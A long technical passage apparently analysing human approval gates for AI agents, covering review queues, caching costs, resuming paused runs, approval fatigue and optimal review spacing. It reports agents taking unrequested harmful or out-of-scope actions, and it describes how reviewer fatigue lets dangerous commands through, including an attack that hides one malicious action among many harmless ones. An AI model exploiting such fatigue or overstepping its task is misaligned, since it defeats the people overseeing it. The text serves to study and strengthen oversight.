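where θ is the cost of occupying her time, including the delay to everything behind it, κ is how quickly checking reduces the risk, and K is the loss from a missed error. A longer queue raises θ and therefore the threshold. In one of their examples, making risky outputs more common raises the threshold from about 11% to 33%, because careful checks of those outputs lengthen the queue. A team that measures only the wait could mistake this for an improvement in its reviewing.

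In public projects on GitHub, by contrast, agents' pull requests merged several times faster than people's, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026), possibly because many of them never had to wait for another person's review. The developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of its pull requests, while 21.5% of human pull requests were examined only by their author. The share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, while human review was becoming less common at the company. Agarwal and colleagues warn that some of their trends reverse under equally defensible choices of analysis.

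Neither study measures approvals in the middle of a task. A pull request usually comes at the end, so the developer or agent waits only once and can work on something else in the meantime. An agent with 19 gates would wait 19 times, and each wait would hold up the rest of its task.

### Shortening the wait

A reviewer could protect her other work from interruptions by answering requests in *batches*, say every two hours. If getting back to that work takes a minute each time, handling four requests together saves about three minutes. A finished pull request that arrives at a random time would wait about an hour on average. A task with many gates would wait much longer in total, because the agent reaches its next gate five minutes after an approval, often just after the reviewer has left, and then waits nearly two hours for the next batch. With four batches a day, 19 gates would take almost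 five days. Batching therefore suits final reviews much better than gates every ten steps.

She could also give priority to short reviews. With the mix of three-minute and 33-minute reviews at 75% utilisation, the average wait falls from 29 minutes to about 14 if she always picks a short request first but doesn't break off a long one. Short requests then wait 11 minutes and long ones 44, while the total amount of reviewing stays the same. But the long requests may be the important ones, such as a change to the stored date format, and a request to delete a branch takes seconds to read, yet approving it can do serious damage. The harness would therefore need to rank requests by risk as well as length.

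A *guaranteed response time* limits how long the agent can wait for a decision. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, gives the example of a purchasing agent that must get a manager's approval for orders of €50,000 or more. If no decision arrives within 600 seconds, the system denies the order. If the system approved it automatically instead, large orders would go through without review whenever managers were busiest.

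Such a guarantee requires spare capacity. Under the simple queue model, with five gates per task, 7% of requests in the four-tasks example would wait more than ten minutes for a review to start. The share rises to 22% with ten gates, 49% with 15 and 87% with 19. To start on 95% of requests within ten minutes, the reviewer could spend only about 19% of her time on reviews. She could do other work in between if she could drop it at once.

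A second full-time reviewer would reduce the wait at 19 gates per task from 114 minutes to less than two. Each reviewer would be busy for just under half the day, but would often have to catch up on the history of a task that the other had been following. A reviewer in another time zone would have to catch up in the same way, but could also deal with requests that would otherwise wait overnight. *SARC* argues that an organisation can't choose its rule for requesting approval independently of its staffing, because sending more requests to the same people makes every request wait longer.

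Finally, the agent could *continue with reversible work* while it waits. In the invoice task, it could carry on to the next gate in a separate copy of the code. If the developer approves the first request, the next ten steps are already done, which saves five minutes. She may also find two requests when she arrives and answer both, saving another twelve-minute wait. If she rejects the first request, those ten steps are wasted, which is a real risk for plans because Claude Code users reject 39% of the ones they see. The method also doesn't suit actions the agent can't take back, such as sending a message to a customer.

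An agent that keeps working while it waits for approval can file a second and third request before the reviewer answers the first, so a fixed number of tasks no longer limits the waiting. The harness can restore a limit by stopping an agent once it has two unanswered requests. With four tasks in progress, the reviewer would then never have more than eight requests to answer.

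## What the agent must reload after a pause

When the developer answers a request, the harness must resend the task's history to the model before the agent can take another step. After a long wait, the provider may charge 25 times as much for this text as it would after a short one, and the files the agent was working on may have changed.

### Why the history goes back to the model

Because model calls are stateless, anything the agent needs to know about the first 20 steps must be in the prompt for step 21. Providers measure and price this text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose each step adds b tokens to the history, and each call also includes h tokens that don't depend on the history's length, such as instructions. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* gives the total input over n steps as

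$$T_{\text{replay}} = nh + b\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}, \qquad T_{\text{dep}} = nh$$

The first total is for a harness that replays the full history, and the second is for one that sends only what the next step depends on. Proposition 12 in the paper establishes the quadratic and linear growth rates. It also shows that if every step needs the previous step's result, no harness working step by step can do better than linear growth, because it must send at least that result each time.

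Dividing the first total by the second gives a ratio of 1 + b(n − 1)/2h, which rises steadily with n. On an artificial 64-step task, replay used 7.1 times as many input tokens, so each step's record was about a fifth as long as the fixed part of the prompt. At 400 steps, the same formula gives a ratio of about 40. Caching reduced the ratio at 64 steps to 1.72 in a model that counts only the tokens a provider must process afresh, so this isn't a ratio of bills.

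The researchers also gave GPT-6 Astra chains of 16 maths problems in which each problem used the previous answer. On 70 new chains, replaying the history took an average of 35,124 input tokens per chain, compared with 3,217 for short prompts plus a check of each answer. The final answer was right in 67 chains with replay and in all 70 with short prompts. The extra checks may explain that difference, but leaving out the rest of the history did not visibly reduce accuracy.

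In a chain of maths problems, it's clear what the next step depends on. But a coding agent at step 150 might need a file it read at step 12, and it's hard to predict which one, and replaying everything removes the need to guess.

### How caching works and when it expires

As a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate results for each token and uses them when handling later tokens. *Prompt caching* stores these results for the opening part of a prompt, so a later call with the same opening can reuse them. The table gives prices per million tokens in November 2026, from Anthropic's *Prompt caching* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*.

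| Model and cache option | Minimum lifetime | Uncached input | Writing to the cache | Reading from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, default | 5 minutes | $4 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extended | 1 hour | $4 | $8 | $0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, default | 30 minutes | $8 | $10 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, extended | 12 hours | $8 | $20 | $0.40 |

Anthropic counts the cache's five-minute lifetime from the start of a request, so if the model spends four minutes on its response, the next call must start within about one minute to reuse the cached text. Each reuse restarts the five minutes at no extra charge.

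In the invoice example, 12 minutes of waiting and 5 of review leave 17 minutes between calls. Claude's default cache expires in that time at every gate, but the other three options do not. A request that waits 16 hours overnight exceeds all four minimum lifetimes, although OpenAI may keep an entry longer.

A cache can also become useless before it expires, because the start of the prompt must match exactly and the model has to reprocess everything after the first change. A reviewer's correction usually leaves the cache usable, since the harness adds it at the end. But if the harness updates the time at the top of the prompt when it resumes, the model has to process the whole history again. On older Claude models, even a typed correction could have a similar effect, because it caused the API to remove the model's earlier reasoning from the prompt.

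### What an expired cache costs

Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens, there is a gate every 20 steps, and the cache expires at every gate. A 200-step task resumes nine times, after steps 20, 40 and so on up to 180. The model re-reads 20,000 tokens the first time and 180,000 the last, for a total of 900,000. A 400-step task resumes 19 times and re-reads 3.8 million. With c tokens per step, the total is

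$$\text{Reloaded tokens} = \frac{c\,n}{2}\left(\frac{n}{k} - 1\right)$$

Doubling the length of the task therefore makes the reloading about four times as large. Halving the gate spacing roughly doubles it.

When Claude's default cache expires during a pause, the agent's context must be written to the cache again at $5 per million tokens instead of read at $0.20. This adds $4.32 to the 200-step task and $18.24 to the 400-step task. Without expirations, the input for the two tasks would cost about $5 and $18, so the pauses roughly double the input bill. Both the original input cost and the added cost grow with the square of the task's length.

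Reloading still costs much less than the reviewer's time. If an hour of her time costs her employer $60 and she spends five minutes at each gate, her time costs $50 on the 200-step task and $100 on the 400-step task. Reloading costs about $4 on the shorter task and $18 on the longer one.

The cost of reloading grows faster than the cost of the approver's labour and would overtake it at about 2,100 steps. But the history would then be 2.1 million tokens long, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens. The agent would therefore reach the context limit and need a different method before reloading became the larger cost.

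Reloading accounts for more of the total cost when the reviewer approves quickly but is slow to notice requests. If she needed only 30 seconds at each gate, her labour on the 400-step task would cost $10, less than the reloading. Long prompts can also carry a surcharge. GPT-6 Astra's input and cache rates double for any request with more than 272,000 input tokens, which would apply to six of the 19 resumptions. At that model's prices, writing the 3.8 million tokens again would cost about $72 with the surcharge and $47.50 without it.

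Claude's one-hour cache would easily avoid most of this expense if the reviewer always responded within the hour. It costs $3 more per million tokens written, but the harness writes each token only once if the cache never expires. For the 400-step task, the longer cache would add $1.20 and save $18.24.

The harness could also keep the five-minute cache from expiring by sending a request every few minutes that produces no output. Each request costs $0.20 per million tokens, so 24 of them, enough for about two hours, cost as much as letting the cache expire. For an overnight pause, letting it expire is cheaper.

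An expired cache also slows the agent's first response. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201*, responses to cached prompts started 7% sooner than responses to uncached ones at 1,024 tokens, and 67% sooner above 150,000 tokens. The reviewer is unlikely to notice the difference after a twelve-minute wait.

### Compaction and what it may lose

Every model has a limit on how much text it can take in at once, so an agent on a long enough task can't reload its full history. Many harnesses use *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary. Suppose the harness compacts the history to 20,000 tokens whenever it reaches 100,000, and does this before pausing if that happens at a gate. The context then grows from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens over 80 steps, and the cycle repeats.

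| Task length | Resumptions | Tokens reloaded, full history | Tokens reloaded, with compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 9 | 0.9 million | 0.42 million |
| 400 steps | 19 | 3.8 million | 0.92 million |
| 800 steps | 39 | 15.6 million | 1.92 million |

With compaction, doubling the length of the task roughly doubles the total number of tokens reloaded, because the agent never has to reload more than 100,000 tokens after a pause. The ordinary input between gates also grows linearly for the same reason. Cutting off the oldest text at a context limit would have the same effect on growth.

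The summary changes the beginning of the prompt, so OpenAI warns that compaction can reset cache reuse. Compacting just before a long pause therefore makes sense, since the cache will probably expire anyway. But it's also risky, because the reviewer's answer might concern something the summary dropped. For example, the agent might have noticed early on that another team's reports use the stored dates. If the summary left this out and the developer's correction concerned those reports, the agent would have to search for them again.

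Such searches can cancel the savings. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* analyses a task with two chains of n steps each, in which the second chain needs the results of the first in a scrambled order. If C is the number of results that fit in the prompt and S the number that fit in storage outside it, the fewest possible model calls grow in proportion to

$$\frac{n^2}{C+S} + n$$

The number of calls grows linearly with n if the agent can keep all the results, but with the square of n if it can keep only a fixed number and has to produce the others again. This task is deliberately awkward, and most real tasks probably reuse less of their early work. But it shows that compaction makes the cost linear only if the agent can do without what it dropped or retrieve it cheaply from elsewhere.

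The harness should therefore shorten the prompt without deleting the log. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends keeping an unalterable record of the original events and storing each summary separately, with a link to its source. If a summary left out the reports, the harness can then write a better one from the record, which would be impossible if the summary had overwritten it.

### Saving and restoring a paused run

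A program that waits overnight for approval may crash or restart, so the harness needs to save the run outside the program's memory. This includes the conversation, the proposed action, a list of completed steps and any files the agent has changed. When the approval arrives, the harness loads all this, adds the decision to the prompt and calls the model again.

Frameworks differ in how much they enforce when a run resumes. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports that LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves checkpoints of the agent's state but doesn't require evidence that a step ran before treating it as done. Workflow engines such as Temporal and Airflow do require that evidence and can refuse an action that breaks the workflow, but a developer has to define the workflow in advance.

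Restoring an accurate record doesn't ensure that the agent follows it. Zhang and colleagues tested agents on simulated projects, such as buying equipment, in which the user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others again after they were finished. The agent had to carry out each step once unless the user clearly told it to redo the step. In one run, the user again mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained, and the agent repeated the step even though an accurate checklist showed it as done.

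Without step-by-step reasoning, the openly available model Qwen3-235B handled 38% of projects error-free when it had only the transcript. An exact checklist raised this to 55%, and an explicit instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. It reached 98% when software also refused actions that conflicted with the record. With reasoning, the differences shrank, and refusing actions no longer had a clear advantage over giving instructions.

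The experiment didn't include approval pauses, but an agent that resumes after one also has to work out from a record what it has already done. Having software refuse actions works best when the software can determine from the record alone whether a step is allowed. In another test, the software had to judge from free text whether an action was due, and its mistakes made a smaller model perform worse than it did with only the transcript.

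A crash can make the saved record unreliable. Suppose a reviewer approves an €80 refund, the payment service sends it, and the harness crashes before recording the payment. The saved run still shows the refund as approved but unpaid, so simply restarting it would refund the customer twice.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a remedy in which the harness records the intended action and an identifier before it contacts the service, and reuses the identifier if it retries. A service that recognises the identifier can return the earlier result instead of issuing the refund again. If the service can't do this, somebody has to check whether the refund went through.

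### When the approved action no longer fits

The developer approves an action based on what the agent knew when it stopped. If a colleague changes the invoice module overnight, a fix that passed its tests at 16:56 may break something when the agent merges it at 9:00. Security engineers call this kind of gap between checking a condition and acting on it a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The harness can detect changes made during the pause by saving the version of each relevant file with the approval request and comparing it with the current version after approval. If no file has changed, the agent can go ahead. Otherwise, it can rerun the tests and ask the developer again only if the proposed change or the test results are different.

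For other actions, the approval can include limits. An agent might ask to buy 200 monitors at €240 each, and the price might rise to €260 before the manager answers. If she approved "200 monitors at up to €250 each, until noon", software could cancel the order without another decision from her. A support agent should also check for new messages before it sends an approved reply, because the customer may have written again to say the problem has gone away.

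How often these conflicts occur depends on the length of the wait and how quickly the surroundings change. If changes to something the agent relies on arrive at random at an average rate of a per hour, the chance of at least one during a wait of w hours is

$$P = 1 - e^{-aw}$$

If colleagues change the invoice module once every 20 working hours on average, the chance of at least one change is about 1.4% during a 17-minute pause and 33% during a full working day. Over 19 such pauses, the chance is about 24%. Many of these changes would be harmless, so fewer would cause real conflicts.

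If the pauses are equally long, the expected number of changes grows in proportion to the number of gates. It grows faster if a queue makes the pauses longer, and it may also grow faster because a longer task relies on more files. If an agent has read 10 modules by step 200 and 20 by step 400, twice as many could become out of date during a pause at step 400 as during one at step 200. If the number of modules rises steadily and the agent continues to rely on all of them, the expected number of changes grows roughly with the square of the task's length, even without a queue.

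An approval can also arrive after someone has reassigned the work. Suppose the developer's team gives up waiting and starts a second agent on the invoice task. The next morning, the developer finds the first agent's request and approves it. The first agent resumes from its saved state, which has no record of the second agent, so it could overwrite the new work.

Cancelling the old request would normally prevent this, but the cancellation might fail or arrive too late. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a safer method, which gives each assignment of the task a higher number than the last. The code repository accepts changes only from an agent with the current number, so it rejects the first agent's change even though the developer approved it. The second agent's change still has to pass the usual tests and review.

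## How reviewers' accuracy falls as approvals accumulate

Anthropic uses the term *approval fatigue* for when people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. If this makes the fiftieth approval less reliable than the first, a team needs more review to get the same protection. The costs so far, in minutes and dollars, don't depend on whether the reviewer is right, so this extra review should be added to them.

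Measuring only labour can hide a drop in reviewers' accuracy. A tired reviewer who approves in five seconds spends less time than a fresh one who reads for a minute, so approval appears to take less labour as its accuracy falls.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 comes closest to measuring this decline. Only 13.6% of its 1,053 paid testers blocked a dangerous command. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation concerned permission prompts. The command appeared partway through the session and replaced only the text of a real prompt, so approving it did no damage.

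The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The automatic check used in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

Anthropic's commercial interest and the artificial setting limit what can be concluded from the 17% and 5% figures. The announcement also omits the number of testers behind them and how often testers blocked harmless commands.

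It also doesn't say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command would appear. If the command always appeared after an hour, the testers who had seen 50 prompts by then would be the fastest clickers, and they may have been careless from the start. In that case, the 5% would reflect how hasty people behave rather than how 50 prompts affect an ordinary person.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have included more work where serious harm is easier to cause.

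People can catch much more than 13.6% in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to allow or deny every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. The prompts described each action in plain language, bad requests were common, and the whole job took about two and a half minutes. An unwanted lounge pass is also a different kind of problem from a destructive command, so the two catch rates aren't directly comparable.

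### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose a team wants to stop half of all dangerous commands, and blocks a command if any reviewer objects. If each reviewer catches a share a of dangerous commands and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of m reviewers catches a given command is

$$1 - (1-a)^m$$

If each reviewer independently catches 17% of dangerous commands, the team needs four reviewers to stop at least half of them and 13 to stop 90%. If each reviewer catches 5%, the team needs 14 to stop at least half and 45 to stop 90%.

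When reviewers' accuracy falls during a task, the number of reviews needed grows faster than the number of prompts. If accuracy drops from 17% to 5% after the 50th prompt, a task with 50 prompts takes 200 reviews, at four per prompt. A task with 100 prompts takes 900, or 4.5 times as many, because each of the last 50 prompts needs 14 reviewers. If accuracy then stays at 5%, growth soon becomes almost linear again: 200 prompts take 2,300 reviews and 400 take 5,100.

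A real team would probably keep one reviewer and accept more misses instead of putting 14 people on one prompt. Out of 100 dangerous commands, a reviewer misses 83 early in a session and 95 later, an increase of 14%. With fatigue, each catch takes more than three times as much reviewing, but the added harm is relatively small because even the fresh testers missed most of the commands.

The figures of four and 14 are also too optimistic, because real reviewers aren't independent. They read the same text, often have the same training and deadlines, and may be less careful if they know a colleague will check too. Suppose a third of dangerous commands look suspicious and each reviewer catches 51% of those, but nobody notices the other two-thirds. The average catch rate is still 17%, but no number of reviewers could stop more than a third of the dangerous commands.

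Anthropic's results show this kind of overlap between people and the automatic check. The check let 116 dangerous commands through. Testers would have blocked about 16 of those if their decisions had been unrelated to the check's, but they blocked six. Using both together would have raised the number of dangerous commands blocked from 937 to 943.

AI reviewers also tend to miss some of the same errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93, so adding reviewers helped. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A human approver might also fail to notice that a request leaves out an important fact.

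### Why people reject plans more often than permissions

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, but plans may also deserve rejection more often. A developer can reject a safe plan because she wants a different design, whereas most permission requests are for routine commands, such as running the tests.

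The 3% rejection rate is hard to interpret even on its own. If users caught 13.6% of the requests that deserved rejection and rejected no others, then 22% of all requests deserved rejection, which is hard to believe when most commands are routine. Either real users catch far more than the testers did, or they made many of the rejections for other reasons, such as wanting the agent to try something else.

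Every substituted command in the experiment deserved rejection, but the testers approved 86% of them, so harmless requests don't fully explain the low rejection rate. Anthropic didn't run the same test with dangerous plans, so we don't know whether people would have caught more of those.

Wu and colleagues come closer to comparing the same people's attention to different tasks, because many of the developers who reviewed code carefully also approved actions without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, were more likely to approve without looking closely. Ignorance of the risks therefore seems unlikely to explain the behavior, although heavy users of agents may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

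Yan's results suggest that people can pay attention to individual permission requests when the consequences are obvious. Among participants who had to allow or deny every action, 88% allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. Both prompts had the same format, and neither action was part of the task. A shell command that deletes a folder is much harder to read than "post publicly that the user is traveling".

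Both explanations for the difference between 39% and 3% are probably partly right. To test them fairly, researchers would need to plant equally serious faults in plans and in commands, then count how many of each reviewers caught. Without such a test, a team shouldn't assume that a reviewer catches 39% of bad plans.

### Habituation and vigilance

The idea of approval fatigue comes from older research on habituation and vigilance. *Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Wu and colleagues cite research showing that people pay less attention to warnings the more often they see them. *Vigilance* is the ability to keep watching for something rare. Wu and colleagues also cite evidence that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. Bainbridge observed in 1983 that the more a system does by itself, the less practice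 its operator has when she needs to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this "irony of automation" to agents.

The remedy depends on which of these problems a reviewer has. If she has become habituated to the prompts, fewer or more varied ones should help, even in a long session. If her vigilance is failing, a break should help, even if she then sees the same number of prompts. Anthropic's figures don't separate the two problems, because a tester who has seen more prompts has usually also been working longer.

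Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest, although the pull requests didn't get smaller. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

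Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of code quality, and the agents received updates during the study. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned to trust good code would have inspected it just as closely. However, comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers inspect code, because a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. The study gives reason to suspect that accuracy fell but can't show by how much.

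Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. A search engine returns results for people to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions, which requires them to keep track of a plan as it unfolds. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Software that learned from those approvals to approve similar requests automatically could make a tired reviewer's habits permanent.

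### A model of a tiring reviewer

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, from June 2026, uses a simple model to work out what fatigue would do to the best approval rule. A guard, meaning software that scores the risk of each action, sends every action above a threshold to a person. After ℓ reviews, the chance that she judges a dangerous action correctly is

$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \cdot \max(0,\, \ell - C)\bigr)$$

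where C is her capacity, the number of reviews she can do before her accuracy starts to fall. If C is 25, she is always right for the first 25 reviews. Her accuracy is 80% at the 35th review and 50% at the 50th, and it stays at 20% from the 65th onwards.

The simulation applied this to 125 deliberately difficult agent actions, of which the author had labelled 83 as needing approval or blocking.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
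|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Having the reviewer check every request works worse because her accuracy falls as she handles harmless ones, before some of the dangerous ones arrive. Reviewing too few also works badly, since the guard then lets dangerous actions through without asking her.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25 and a guard that sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the guard sends only 26% of routine actions, the attack doesn't start to work until there are about 100 harmless actions.

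The paper acknowledges that its fatigue curve is assumed rather than measured, and calls for a study to fit the curve to real reviewers. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes when fresh, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulated reviewer also never recovers from fatigue.

The argument itself doesn't require a perfect fresh reviewer. Reviewing a selection of actions stops more dangerous ones than reviewing everything if

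$$s > \frac{a_{\text{all}}}{a_{\text{some}}}$$

where s is the share of dangerous actions that the selection includes, and the two values of a are the reviewer's average catch rates when she sees everything and when she sees only the selection. Suppose a task has 1,000 actions, and she catches 17% of the dangerous ones in her first 50 reviews and 5% after that. If she reviews everything, her average catch rate is 5.6%. A guard that sends her only 50 actions would do better if those 50 included more than a third of the dangerous ones.

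Choosing 50 actions at random would include only 5% of the dangerous ones, so the guard has to be reasonably good at recognising danger. If accuracy didn't fall at all, the ratio would be 1, and reviewing a selection could never stop more dangerous actions than reviewing everything. The case for reviewing fewer actions on safety grounds alone therefore depends on how steeply reviewers' accuracy falls in practice.

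### Fewer gates, planted errors and rest

The most obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often and for larger pieces of work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent could present each logical unit of work as a batch once it is finished, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. The reviewer might then answer five prompts instead of fifty. But each batch takes longer to read, and people miss defects even in short pieces of code.

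Seeing fewer prompts doesn't necessarily make people more accurate. In Yan's study, one group saw all 18 prompts, while a second saw only ten because a model had approved the other eight actions. The second group spent longer on each prompt (about 12 seconds, compared with eight) but blocked a smaller share of the actions that went beyond the task (53.9%, compared with 59.6%). The extra time may only reflect harder decisions, since seven of their ten prompts were for such actions. Eighteen prompts may also be too few to tire anyone, so we can't infer much from this result about what happens after 50.

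Asking for approval less often also has drawbacks. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) concludes that every method in commercial use for reducing approval fatigue either lets the agent do more unchecked or relies on a correctly configured safeguard, such as a sandbox that isolates the agent from other systems.

A team can measure its reviewers' accuracy by planting known errors among real requests. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls this habituation testing and requires the system to block each planted action before it takes effect. Reid and colleagues also suggest replaying past cases that someone has had plenty of time to judge correctly, to see what reviewers miss under their normal workload. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what AI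 monitors flag at leading AI companies.

Such tests need roughly 100 planted dangerous commands early in sessions and another 100 late to reliably tell a 17% catch rate from a 5% one. With one planted command in every 50 prompts, that takes 10,000 prompts, so a team would have to pool its reviewers' results. Planting commands more often would give an answer sooner, but it might also make reviewers more alert, because dangerous commands would no longer be rare. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge performance.

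Rotation and rest are easier to arrange. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforcing breaks and dividing long tasks into shifts for several people. Yu and colleagues suggest limiting how much agent code any one person reviews and rechecking long runs of approvals. None of these studies tested whether a break restores accuracy. Even if a break fully restored the early catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, the reviewer would still miss about five in six dangerous commands. Each new reviewer also has to catch up on the task's history, so on a long task it makes more sense to change reviewers when a piece of work is finished than after a fixed number of prompts.

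## How far apart to place the reviews

Each review takes up the reviewer's time and keeps the agent waiting, but longer gaps between reviews let the agent build more work on an unnoticed mistake. The best spacing balances these two effects. Since the 1970s, computer engineers have studied a very similar trade-off in deciding how often a long computation should save its work.

### Saving a long computation

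A scientific simulation may run for days. If the computer crashes before the program has saved anything, the whole run is lost. The program therefore saves its state from time to time, and after a crash it restarts from the last save, or *checkpoint*. Each save takes time.

Suppose a save takes C minutes, the program works for T minutes between saves, and crashes occur at random at an average rate of ε per minute. Saving costs C/T minutes for every minute of work. A crash comes halfway through an interval on average and destroys T/2 minutes of work, so crashes cost εT/2 minutes for every minute of work. The total overhead is

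$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\varepsilon T}{2}$$

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest when its derivative is zero, which means that C/T² = ε/2, so

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}}$$

Young (1974) derived this rule in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* from a more exact expression by dropping terms that are small when crashes are rare. He applied it to an IBM 360/50 installation where failures were nearly 15 hours apart on average and a save took 15 seconds. The best interval was 21 minutes, at which saving and lost work each took up about 1.2% of the working time, or 2.4% together. The total would have been 5.3% with a save every five minutes and 3.8% with one every hour. Engineers have used the rule for fifty years, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024).

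Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for several crashes in one interval and for crashes during a restart. His corrected interval is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\varepsilon}}\left[1 + \frac{1}{3}\sqrt{\frac{C\varepsilon}{2}} + \frac{C\varepsilon}{18}\right] - C$$

as long as a save takes less than twice the average time between crashes. It keeps the total running time within 0.2% of the true minimum. With five-minute saves and one crash a day, Young's rule gives 120 minutes and Daly's formula gives 117, so the correction hardly matters. With a crash every 15 minutes, they give 12 and 9 minutes. Approval gates are closer to this second case, because a human review can cost a large fraction of the work an agent does between mistakes.

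Daly also found that the time needed to restart after a crash has no effect on the best interval, because it lengthens the run by the same factor at every spacing. Similarly, the minute a reviewer spends typing a correction for each error has little effect on how far apart the reviews should be.

### Errors that stay hidden

Unlike a crash, an agent's wrong decision usually isn't obvious immediately. Supercomputers have hidden errors too, for instance when a flipped bit in memory corrupts a result without stopping the program. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) shows how to combine saves with checks for such errors.

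If the program checks its work only at the end of each interval and saves it only if it passes, an error anywhere in the interval costs the whole interval instead of half. The overhead becomes C/T + εT, where C now includes the check, and the best interval is

$$T = \sqrt{\frac{C}{\varepsilon}}$$

This is about 29% shorter than Young's rule would give for the same C and ε.

The program can also save more often than it checks, which makes sense when saving takes much less time than checking. If a check fails, the program tests its earlier saves until it finds a correct one and redoes the work from there. In an example by Aupy and colleagues with six-second saves and 100-second checks, the best pattern was one check for every three saves. With 60-second saves and 300-second checks, it was one for every two. The benefit was small because the program also spends time checking earlier saves to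 find a correct one.

Saving an agent's conversation and files after every step takes almost no time compared with a human review. A reviewer who finds a mistake after 39 steps could then look for the last good state by checking the middle save, then the middle of whichever half contains the first error, and so on, for at most six saves. If she finds the faulty step, the agent loses only the work after it, about half the segment on average, and the factor of two in Young's rule applies again.

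The harness should also keep its old saves. In one scenario, a ten-day computation kept only its last three saves, and errors were discovered after a random delay. The chance that an error would corrupt all three saves before it was discovered was about 1 in 2,600. When saving became ten times faster, the best interval between saves became shorter, so the last three saves covered less time and the chance rose to about 1 in 2.

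### The best spacing for a perfect reviewer

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* applies the same reasoning to agents in its Theorem 6. It measures cost in agent steps and sets the cost of one review at c. After every k steps, a checker that never makes mistakes examines those steps. If any step was wrong, the agent returns to the last approved state and redoes all k steps.

Each attempt at a segment costs k + c. If every step has the same independent chance ε of being wrong, the attempt succeeds with probability (1 − ε)^k, so a segment takes (1 − ε)^−k attempts on average. A task of n steps has n/k segments, and its expected cost is

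$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k+c)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

The exact best spacing is

$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{\beta}} - c\right), \qquad \beta = -\ln(1-\varepsilon)$$

When errors are rare and each review costs little, the best spacing is close to √(c/ε). The task length n only multiplies the total cost, so a 4,000-step task has the same best spacing as a 400-step one.

Suppose 1% of steps introduce an error and a review takes as long as 25 steps, or 12.5 minutes if each step takes half a minute.

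| Steps between reviews | Chance that the segment contains an error | Cost per step of the finished task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 26.3 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9 |
| 20 | 18% | 2.75 |
| 39 | 32% | 2.43 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.48 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.4 |
| 200 | 87% | 8.4 |

The best spacing is 39 steps. Almost all the cost is reviewing when there is a review after every step, but with 200 steps between reviews, about seven in eight attempts fail, so most of the cost is rework.

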